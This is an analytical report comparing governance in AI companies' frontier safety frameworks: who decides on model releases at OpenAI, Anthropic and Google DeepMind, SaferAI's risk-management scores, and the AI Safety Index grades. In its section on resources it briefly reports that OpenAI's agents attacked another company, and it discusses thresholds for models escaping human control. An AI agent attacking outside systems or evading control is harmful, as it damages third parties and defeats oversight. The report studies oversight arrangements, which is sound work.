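The AI Office's copy would still be evidence, at least to the officials who held it, that the company had written down its thresholds and governance. It could also meet the separate expectation that companies share more with trusted actors. Paragraph VII suggests that a company could simply publish the framework without the sensitive passages and give the officials the full version.

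## Who decides: the governance bodies named in the frameworks

The accountability pledge calls for roles and responsibilities, so readers of a safety framework should be able to learn who assesses a dangerous model, who advises, who decides and who can overrule the decision. OpenAI publicly answers most of these questions and Anthropic answers some. Google DeepMind describes its decisions in detail but does not name who makes them.

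Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reached version 3.3 on 26 May 2026, two versions past the one METR listed in June. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April, and that was still the newest version on its website in late July. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains at version 2, dated 15 April 2025, but in May 2026 the company added a second document to meet Californian and European law. Axios reported in August that OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), so the rules below may soon change.

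### OpenAI

An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the fullest public account of how a signatory makes these decisions. It centres on the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. For every model release the framework covers, the group reviews the evidence, judges how dangerous the model's capabilities are and how much risk remains after safeguards, and recommends what to do. It also approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm and which OpenAI uses to set its thresholds.

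"OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or their designee, makes every final decision, including whether to release a model and how much remaining risk to accept. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster".

Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, and the chair makes the final decision when the group needs one. The chief executive therefore chooses the advisers, can replace all of them within a year, and can act before they have reported. The group meets one part of Campos and colleagues' standard for a challenge function because it makes no release decisions. Its independence is weaker, because the person whose decisions its members question also appoints them.

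There are reasonable arguments for this arrangement. Someone has to answer for a release, and a committee with a veto can spread responsibility so widely that nobody is accountable. A group that could delay any decision could also delay the withdrawal of a dangerous model. But OpenAI could have limited the exception to such emergencies. The framework already has a fast track for rapidly developing risks, in which the chair coordinates with leadership, and the clause on deciding without the group also applies outside it.

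The main check on the chief executive is the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. In a February 2025 report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee's powers more strongly, writing that it can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Neither document requires the chief executive to get the committee's approval before a release, so the directors have to notice a problem and step in.

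Employees provide a smaller check. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. An engineer could use this to find out that leadership had released a model against the group's advice, but the public has no equivalent right.

The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from 28 May 2026 and mostly covers which legal entity is responsible for complying with which law. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for California's rules, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU's Code of Practice. The Irish company's board of directors oversees serious risks "for EU purposes". OpenAI does not explain whether those directors could keep a model off the European market after the chief executive had approved it.

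For release decisions, OpenAI's new document refers readers to the 2025 appendix, which was written for much larger harms. Under the Preparedness Framework, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. The same procedure now applies to both levels of risk, and the same person makes the final decision.

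OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every covered deployment, so "may" looks like a weaker commitment, but it may only reflect the post's wider scope, which includes training. OpenAI could clarify this when it publishes the rewritten framework.

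### Anthropic

Stelling and colleagues report that, of the twelve companies with frameworks, only Anthropic documents a post similar to an executive risk officer, called the Responsible Scaling Officer. In a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to maintaining the post as one of several measures for carrying out the policy. An officer who helps to approve a release is in a poor position to criticise it, so whether the officer can challenge a launch independently depends on what else the job involves.

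Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no counterpart at OpenAI or Google. Its trustees are separate from the board, and their purpose is to keep the company to its public mission. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 of the policy, effective 29 April 2026, expanded the Trust's role in safety decisions by allowing it to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, and by giving it a formal right to regular briefings.

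The Trust's new power to reject reviewers is probably the most valuable, because a company could otherwise pick a friendly one. The briefings matter because trustees can't ask for a review of a problem they haven't heard about. Anthropic mentions no power to hold back a release during a review in its summary of the change.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP introduced the Risk Reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that they go further than system cards. Anthropic must assess both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk its own model adds to that from other companies' models. It must also explain why it decided to continue developing or deploying its models. The company can state in a Risk Report that the risk from the industry as a whole is unacceptably high and still proceed.

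Anthropic's board and the Trust must both approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk. This rule is stricter than any OpenAI has published for its own board. If Anthropic's directors and trustees do nothing, the company cannot proceed in such a case, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can go ahead unless the directors object.

However, Anthropic doesn't need this approval if it concludes, without comparing itself to competitors, that its safeguards are good enough. Its published list of changes, which runs to version 3.3, does not explain how the officer and the chief executive share such decisions.

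### Google DeepMind

Like earlier versions, the current version of Google DeepMind's framework refers to governance bodies without naming them. Version 3.1 adds a three-sentence section called "Governance and Accountability", in which the company states that it has a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure", that it has clearly allocated responsibilities at all levels, and that legal, compliance and safety reviews come with escalation procedures. The section names no committee, executive or post.

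The rest of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is much more specific about the decisions required. When a model reaches a danger level, staff develop safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. At the higher levels, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The "appropriate governance function" must then determine whether the risk is acceptable before the model can be released externally. The same rule covers high-risk uses inside the company when the danger is that a model might escape human control or speed up AI research.

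A footnote also lets this unnamed function allow a low-risk release, for instance to a small number of trusted testers, without the usual assessment of whether the model has reached a critical level. The exception is sensible, since outside testers often need early access, but it makes knowing who grants it more important. The function could be one executive or a committee of ten, and the word "appropriate" suggests that it may differ from case to case.

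*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, describes the update as an overall improvement but the governance section as thin and still reliant on internal judgment. Google DeepMind has published three new versions of its framework since May 2024, so it has had regular opportunities to correct a list of job titles and committees. A defender of Google could say that such a list would soon be out of date because these change often in a very large company. OpenAI avoids that problem by naming posts instead of people.

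### One test result at two companies

The differences are easier to see in an example. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each test an unreleased model and find that it crosses the company's own threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons. Both companies want to launch within weeks.

Anthropic first decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, which can be the hardest part. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models of that strength.

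In this example the answer is clear, so Anthropic moves on to safeguards. Under the 2025 policy, protection for a model that needed stronger safeguards had to meet a fixed standard. If Anthropic could not meet it immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime. Under version 3.3, Anthropic writes a Risk Report that describes the threat, the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for going ahead.

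If Anthropic argues that its safeguards reduce the danger enough, its management can decide, though the list of changes doesn't specify whether one person could do so alone. If it argues partly that competitors already sell models that give the same help, the board and the Trust must both approve.

After that, the Trust can ask for an outside review of the Risk Report and can reject the reviewers Anthropic proposes. Since version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic has also stated explicitly that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it.

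OpenAI's process has more steps, and the company has published nearly all of them. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. The group's chair makes any final decision it needs, so this is the first step at which one person can settle the matter.

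The chair decides only on the advice, but that decision may end the process. After a finding that the model has not reached the threshold, the group can recommend no further action. The framework makes this harder when the automated tests have exceeded their pass marks, as they have in this case.

OpenAI then prepares a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend changes. OpenAI asks the group to keep any further demands as "targeted and non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing the risk.

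The recommendation goes to the chief executive or their designee, who can accept it, reject it or decide without it. This is the second and much more important place where one person can decide alone. The framework sets no qualifications for the designee, so in principle the chief executive could delegate the decision to the executive who most wants the launch, or to the head of safety.

The board's committee may then review the decision, and the board may reverse it. A reversal after release would be less useful than a delay beforehand, because anyone who had already used the model for harm would keep the information they got from it. The committee can delay a release, provided it knows about the problem in time. OpenAI also promises to publish the reasoning behind a major release and, for a model above the High threshold, information about the model's safeguards, though it may redact or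 summarise either.

The procedure is stricter for OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It first used this rule in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

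The speed of the August announcement suggests that OpenAI can pass a warning up to its leaders quickly. But the strength of a halt also depends on how carefully the company decides when to end it. OpenAI's framework leaves the safeguards for the Critical level to a later update, which the company expected to make before any model reached that level. The chief executive has the final say on whether those safeguards are good enough.

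Anthropic involves its board and the Trust when it argues that a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to such a release, but only if it can rigorously confirm what the competitor did and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

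Anthropic's rule sets who approves the argument, and OpenAI's sets what it must contain and who is told about it. The better policy would do both, because a board can approve a bad argument and a chief executive can be wrong about a competitor. Google DeepMind does neither, but lists other companies' model safeguards among the factors it may consider when judging the remaining risk, and leaves that judgment to the same unnamed function.

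### The other nine companies

G42, an Abu Dhabi company, names a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of four specified posts. It gives outsiders more useful information than Google DeepMind does, because a journalist or official would know whom to ask about a decision.

Of the other eight frameworks, only Meta's and Microsoft's had conditions for halting both development and deployment when METR compared them. A decision-maker with no written duty to stop has more freedom than one who must explain breaking a rule. Stelling and colleagues reviewed all twelve frameworks and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development.

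The table's last column describes the bodies involved for the first four companies. For the other eight, it gives METR's December 2025 findings on oversight and halting, which do not identify the person who decides. Meta and xAI have since updated their frameworks.

| Company | Framework and date | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve decisions that rest partly on marginal risk; the Trust can request outside review |
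| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025; Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | Safety Advisory Group advises; chief executive or designee decides; board can reverse |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Unnamed "governance function" accepts risk; unnamed corporate bodies review the framework |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework, by March 2025 | Frontier AI Governance Board of four named posts |
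| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025; updated by July 2026 | Accountability element; can halt development and deployment |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, by March 2025 | Accountability element; can halt development and deployment |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, final version by December 2025; updated by July 2026 | Accountability element; can halt deployment |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, by March 2025 | Accountability element; one halting condition, for development or deployment |
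| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy, by March 2025 | Accountability element; one halting condition, for development or deployment |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework, by March 2025 | Accountability element; one halting condition, for development or deployment |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, by March 2025 | Accountability element; one halting condition, for development or deployment |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, February 2025 | Accountability element; no halting conditions |

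### Whether ordinary corporate governance fills the gaps

Half of these companies are listed on stock exchanges or have a listed parent. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Naver and Google's parent, Alphabet, had boards, audit committees, lawyers and compliance staff long before anyone wrote a safety framework. If critics complain that their frameworks name too few people, these companies could reasonably answer that they see no need to describe those structures again. Google DeepMind seems to take this view when it refers to its "well-established" structure.

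Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 0% for involving internal auditors, but a 0% score means only that the company's framework does not include internal auditors. The company may still have such auditors, and they may have examined an AI release.

Auditors and directors examine what they are sent or what their rules require. The audit committees that American law requires exist chiefly to protect investors from false financial statements. A director on such a committee may ask whether a model could help build weapons, and a good one probably would. But unless the framework requires that question to go to the committee, nobody has failed in a duty if the committee never considers it.

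Suppose a safety team at a listed company concludes on a Monday that a model due out on Thursday is too dangerous. The company has a capable audit committee, but it next meets in six weeks. If no rule requires the team to contact the committee's chair or the launch to wait, the committee has no effect on the release. Adding both rules to the framework would take two sentences and fix this.

A company that actually refers dangerous models to its existing board could be keeping the accountability pledge, since paragraph VI does not require a new committee. The transparency pledge is harder to meet if the company does not disclose this process, because outsiders cannot tell whether it exists.

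### Resources

In the accountability pledge, the companies also committed to sufficient resources, but their frameworks contain very little about resources. OpenAI makes its chief executive or a designee responsible for "resourcing the implementation" of the Preparedness Framework, and its advisory group can recommend investments that future models will need. OpenAI does not specify a budget, headcount or share of computing power. The same person funds the safety work and decides whether to launch.

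Press reports have given more concrete information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the monitoring OpenAI introduced that summer added about 20% in computing overhead. Axios reported that the company was also devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act. Figures like the 20% would help outsiders judge whether resources are sufficient, because computing power spent on monitoring is not available for training or for paying customers. That figure appeared only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and the framework doesn't oblige OpenAI to keep reporting it.

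The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI insisted that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's May 2026 governance document had listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from the published frameworks, because OpenAI has never committed to keeping a team of a certain size or to announcing when it reorganises one.

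Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched a set of ambitious research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed ones. Readers can see whether the work gets done, but not what it costs or whether a shortage of people led Anthropic to choose easier goals.

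The governance section of Google DeepMind's framework does not mention resources. However, the framework repeatedly describes a tradeoff between stronger security and "costs to innovation", so someone at the company is presumably comparing the drawbacks of safeguards with their benefits.

### Regular review

Companies are better at promising to review their frameworks, perhaps because a review takes little effort and commits them to nothing in particular. Google DeepMind promises a review at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework, or the company's adherence to it, has been materially undermined. The review covers both the framework and adherence to it, which is a strength because a company could easily check whether its rules still make sense without checking whether anyone follows them. The results go to the unnamed corporate governance bodies, and the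 framework contains no promise to publish the findings on adherence.

Google DeepMind's record is consistent with this promise. It lists versions from May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, at most nine months apart. Anthropic has published eight versions since September 2023, four of them between February and May 2026. It explains each change on its website and provides marked-up comparisons for most of the recent versions.

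OpenAI promises to review its Preparedness Framework, and "potentially" update it, at least once a year. By April 2026, Version 2 was a year old and OpenAI had not replaced it. The company may have reviewed it on time and decided not to change it, which would keep the promise, but outsiders can't tell whether that review took place. When OpenAI announced the rewrite in August, models were already approaching or reaching the framework's most dangerous level, and Axios noted that most of the document dated back to 2023.

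OpenAI's rules for its newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework, are tighter, probably because of the law. OpenAI commits to an assessment at least every 12 months. Its legal department runs the process, and seven sources, from the advisory group to the general counsel, may propose changes. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. If OpenAI finds that it has not followed the EU's Code of Practice, it must write a plan to correct this. The document contains no matching promise for California, and the Preparedness Framework provides only for "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when an investigation confirms a breach.

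## Scoring the frameworks against risk management practice

Industries such as banking and nuclear power expect more of risk governance than a named decision-maker. SaferAI, the French non-profit behind the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, has scored how much of the rest appears in the signatories' documents. In its study, Stelling and colleagues found a median governance score of 20% across the twelve published frameworks, with Anthropic highest at 49% and Cohere lowest at 7%.

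A reader of a low-scoring company's framework learns little about who would stop a dangerous release, though a low score is not a breach of the accountability pledge.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. Chow (2024), in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, reported that SaferAI had found the risk management of OpenAI, Meta and xAI inadequate. Those ratings covered everything the companies had made public, including system cards and research papers. SaferAI then switched to assessing only safety frameworks, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* covered the results in July 2025.

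Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the switch. A framework commits a company to a continuing practice, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. Large companies publish more than small ones and could score higher for that reason alone. Model cards also vary in depth, even between models from the same company.

Scoring only the frameworks gives companies no credit for good work described elsewhere. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said in 2025 that Google had scored comparatively low despite some good safety research, because its policies contain few solid commitments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, but SaferAI had changed its method, so the drop is poor evidence that either company got worse.

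The study uses 65 criteria in four groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each group counts for a quarter of the overall score. Each criterion has a checklist. To score well on risk tolerance, for example, a company has to state the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths from biological weapons or an amount of financial loss from cyberattacks.

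The possible scores are 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% if it covers it partially and 50% if it covers it moderately but with important gaps. Firm promises score better than phrases such as "we may consider". On some criteria, a company can earn full marks by having outsiders do the work instead of its own staff.

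One researcher did the initial scoring for identification, analysis and treatment, and another did it for governance. Two others then checked all the scores for consistency between companies. The researchers published over 100,000 words explaining the scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so a company can find the passage behind any score it wants to dispute.

### The results

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
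|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
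| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best-of-peers ceiling | 47% | 28–39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best-scoring passage on every criterion from its competitors.

Stelling and colleagues report some figures inconsistently. The governance column comes from their governance table. Their summary table differs from it by one point for four companies, and their discussion differs by more, giving 42% for G42, 39% for OpenAI, 27% for Microsoft and 19% for xAI. They also give three different ceilings for analysis and evaluation. These discrepancies do not change the broad picture, but they are a reason not to read much into a gap of two or three points.

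Outside governance, the frameworks are weakest at identifying new kinds of risk, and no company scores above 10% for its process for doing so. No company states its risk tolerance as a probability of harm or sets a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as blocking a given share of attempts to bypass a model's refusals. The median score for measures against losing control of a model is 6%.

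### Owners, officers and people who can object

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a July scoresheet that applies the same twenty criteria to five of the companies, lists the weights of the governance criteria. Decision-making counts for 25% of the governance score. Advice and challenge, audit, and oversight count for 20% each, culture for 10% and transparency for 5%. Applying these weights to the scores Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic produces the published 49%, so their study evidently used the same weights.

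| Arrangement | Share of governance score | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner for each key risk | 6.25% | Microsoft, 75% | Anthropic and Nvidia 50%; eight at 25% or below |
| Management committee for risk | 6.25% | G42, 90% | Meta 25%; ten at 0% |
| Executive risk officer | 3.3% | Anthropic, 75% | G42 and Cohere 25%; nine at 0% |
| People who can challenge management | 3.3% | OpenAI, G42 and Nvidia, 50% | Anthropic and Meta 25%; seven at 10% or below |
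| Internal audit | 10% | Microsoft, 50% | Anthropic 25%; seven at 0% |
| External audit | 10% | G42, 90% | Anthropic 75%; OpenAI 50% |
| Board committee for risk | 10% | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%; nine at 10% or below |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 3.3% | Anthropic, 90% | Microsoft and xAI 75%; OpenAI 25%; eight at 10% or below |
| Public description of governance | 1.7% | Microsoft, 90% | OpenAI, G42, Naver and Amazon 75%; four at 10% |

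Companies score highest on explaining how they decide whether to release a model, with nine of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They score much lower on assigning responsibility for managing risk. Microsoft scores highest for risk owners because it gives designated senior executives the authority to manage risk. G42 is the only company with a full management committee for risk, and Meta gets partial credit for mentioning a leadership team.

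Anthropic's score of 75% for having an executive risk officer is arguably generous. The officer's duties include approving the training and release of models, but Campos and colleagues want a risk officer who makes no such decisions. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from the policy whether the officer makes decisions or challenges them, and they lowered the score for that reason.

The criteria score advising management separately from being able to challenge it. OpenAI gets 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, a committee that advises management, but only 50% for challenge, because the company's leaders can decide without the group. Nvidia also gets 50% for challenge because it interviews its engineers about capabilities and threats. That seems too generous, because an interview may bring out an engineer's concern but gives the engineer no standing to object if a manager ignores it.

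Reports to senior management are more common. OpenAI and Anthropic score 75% because their staff write formal reports on capabilities and safeguards. Amazon scores 50% because the testing team must report any model that crosses a threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of its development, the chief security officer and the lawyers. xAI and Cohere score 0%. For having a central team that coordinates all the company's work on AI risk, nine companies score 0% and Nvidia scores highest, at 50%.

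Emergency plans vary just as much. Nvidia scores highest, at 75%, because it commits to regular safety drills. Anthropic and G42 score 50%, and five companies, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft, score 10% or less.

### Auditors and boards

Microsoft scored 50% for internal audit based on its statement that its framework falls under the company's wider governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". Internal audit is worth 10% of the governance score, so that statement contributes 5 of Microsoft's 24 points. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only check that staff had followed procedure. Amazon and Nvidia, which are also large listed companies, wrote nothing comparable and scored 0%. They could probably earn the same points quickly by adding a similar statement.

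G42 leads on external audit because it promises a yearly check that it is following its framework and seeks expert advice on its assessments. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written its safeguards report on time without checking whether the safeguards worked.

OpenAI's promises have almost the opposite gap, since they do not include an audit of whether the company follows its framework as a whole. Outsiders do check its security and try to break its safeguards, which gives direct evidence of whether these protections work. Cohere scores 25% for outside penetration tests (hired hackers looking for weaknesses in its systems) and for testing its models with external parties. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI score 10% each.

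Stelling and colleagues also checked whether each company promises to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without suppression. All twelve companies score 0%. The criterion falls under risk treatment, so it does not affect the governance scores. However, it matters for the pledge on outside involvement because a company can truthfully explain that outsiders tested its model and still control what the public learns from the tests.

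Naver ranks only seventh of the twelve companies for governance, with 17%, but it ties with OpenAI at 90% on board oversight. Naver's board or its risk management committee makes the final decision on a risky model, while OpenAI's directors may review a decision and reverse it. Naver's rule is stronger on paper because nothing happens until the directors act. Anthropic scores only 25% on board oversight because its board has no committee dedicated to risk, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust earns it 75% on a separate criterion for oversight bodies outside the board. Ten companies score 0% on that criterion.

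### Speaking up and telling the public

Anthropic scored 90% for speaking up because it made several specific promises. Staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Complaints about the officer can go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise an employer, in ways that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns.

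Microsoft scores 75% for anonymous reporting channels with protection from retaliation. xAI, which is below the median for governance, also scores 75% because it protects staff who report breaches or warn government agencies of imminent threats to the public. In its framework, OpenAI mentions a whistleblower policy but does not promise protection from retaliation.

The transparency criteria are whether a company reports its risks, describes its governance, and shares information with governments and competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI score 75% for reporting risks. G42 and Anthropic score 90% for sharing information because each specifies what it will share and with whom, while OpenAI scores 10%.

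These criteria make up 5% of the governance score, or a little over 1% of the total. Google DeepMind could get full marks on all three and gain less than one point overall. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, make transparency one of three outcomes. SaferAI's separate marks for publishing test results, which count under risk treatment, are a better guide to the transparency pledge. Anthropic leads there with 77%, followed by OpenAI and Microsoft with 64% and Google DeepMind with 43%.

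### Known practices that companies leave out

Governance has the highest ceiling of the four groups and the largest gap between ceiling and median, at 55 points. The gap is 33 points for treatment, 31 for identification, and between 11 and 22 for analysis and evaluation, depending on which ceiling is right.

Stelling and colleagues think governance may have an "adoption problem", because companies can copy existing practices from banks and airlines, while risk analysis has an "innovation problem", because the methods may not exist yet. A company would score about 37% on governance, nearly twice the median, just by combining Microsoft's risk owners, G42's committee and external audits, Anthropic's risk officer and speak-up rules, and OpenAI's advisory group and board powers.

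This argument calls for caution because nobody has run a company with all these arrangements at once, and a structure that suits one developer may not suit another. Promises are also easier for some companies to make than for others. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). G42, for example, promises that its governance board will deal with a dangerous model, which requires very little of the company until it has such a model.

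The low scores of Microsoft and Amazon are harder to explain, since both have long experience of audit and compliance yet score well below Anthropic and OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governing frontier AI may need practices that ordinary corporate governance lacks, that these companies have not carried their existing practices over into their frameworks, or that developers of less capable models face less pressure to be specific. The second explanation best fits the internal audit scores. If it is right, part of the adoption problem is that companies have not written down practices they already have, which is easier to fix.

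### What puts Anthropic first

Anthropic's overall score is the average of its four group scores:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25

For OpenAI the sum is:

(32 + 28 + 38 + 35) ÷ 4 = 33.25

Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point overall because it scores 14 points higher on governance. OpenAI is ahead on identification and analysis, and Anthropic is slightly ahead on treatment. With governance excluded, Anthropic's average falls to about 29% and OpenAI's to about 33%, which would put OpenAI first by more than three points.

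The lead is fragile, because the two companies would tie at 34.25 if OpenAI's governance score were the 39% printed in the study's discussion. G42's rank depends even more on governance, without which it would drop from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

Giving each group a quarter of the total is reasonable, but it isn't the only option. Someone who cares most about whether a company has thought through how its models could cause harm would put OpenAI first. The governance column is the relevant one for the accountability pledge, and Anthropic's lead there is too wide for a small scoring error to remove.

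### How far to trust the scores

The scores measure promises, so a company with careful practices but a framework that gives little detail scores poorly. Stelling and colleagues chose criteria that they think companies ought to address in public, and they regard a lack of detail as a fault in itself. They also checked whether a framework includes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could score well on external audit even if it hired auditors who knew too little about AI to find anything.

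Scoring also depends on judgement, and comparing the study with the Future of Life Institute's scoresheet gives some idea of how much. Anthropic's policy was the same version in July 2025 as in the study, but its scores differ by 25 points on five of the twenty governance criteria, higher in the study on three and lower on two. The totals are 48% and 49%. OpenAI's framework did not change either, yet the study gives it 50% for challenge and for external audit, compared with 75% for each on the scoresheet, and a governance total three points lower. The Future of Life Institute does not name its scorers, so some of these differences may come from different people doing the scoring. Scores on individual criteria are therefore rough, though the totals are more consistent.

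Two of the five companies had changed their documents, and their scores fell further. Google DeepMind went from 16% to 11% after it replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". xAI went from 23% to 16% after its final framework changed several promises in the draft to things it "may" do. Meta stayed at 15%.

G42's result needs a separate warning because SaferAI helped write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. A framework written with SaferAI's help is likely to match SaferAI's criteria, and G42 has the second-highest governance score. Leaving G42 out lowers the median from 20% to 17% and, using the scoresheet's weights, the ceiling from 75% to about 70%. The finding that companies could do far better by copying one another still holds.

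Anthropic's scores are out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic has published five versions since then, most recently version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Version 3.0, which GovAI describes as a substantial update, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. That promise had contributed to Anthropic's 50% score for its policy on halting development. A zero on that criterion alone would lower its overall score by about 1.6 points, enough to put Anthropic behind OpenAI. The Trust's new powers over outside reviews might recover some points under governance. Anthropic's first place applies to version 2.2, and the current policy has not been scored on the same criteria.

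## Grading companies on conduct and disclosure

SaferAI's scores would not change if a company ignored its own safety framework, but other trackers try to grade what companies do and how much they tell the public. The broadest is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose reviewers gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability and failed four of the nine companies they graded.

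### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 edition covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral AI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai). All except Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek signed the Seoul commitments. The institute chose companies mainly for the strength of their models, so it did not grade thirteen signatories, including Microsoft, Amazon and IBM.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used company documents, press reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave letter grades, each in the domains closest to their field. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then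 averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. One could base a governance grade mostly on a company's legal structure, and another mostly on its treatment of staff who object. This lets an expert discount a policy that sounds good but does little in practice, which a checklist like SaferAI's can't easily do. But readers can't reconstruct a grade, because the institute publishes the evidence and selected comments but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

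Letter grades can also make a small change look large. Between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and its grade fell from C+ to C. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66, a C+.

### Grades for governance and accountability

| Company | Signed in Seoul or later | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
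| Anthropic | Yes | A- | B- | B |
| OpenAI | Yes | C- | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | D | C- | C- |
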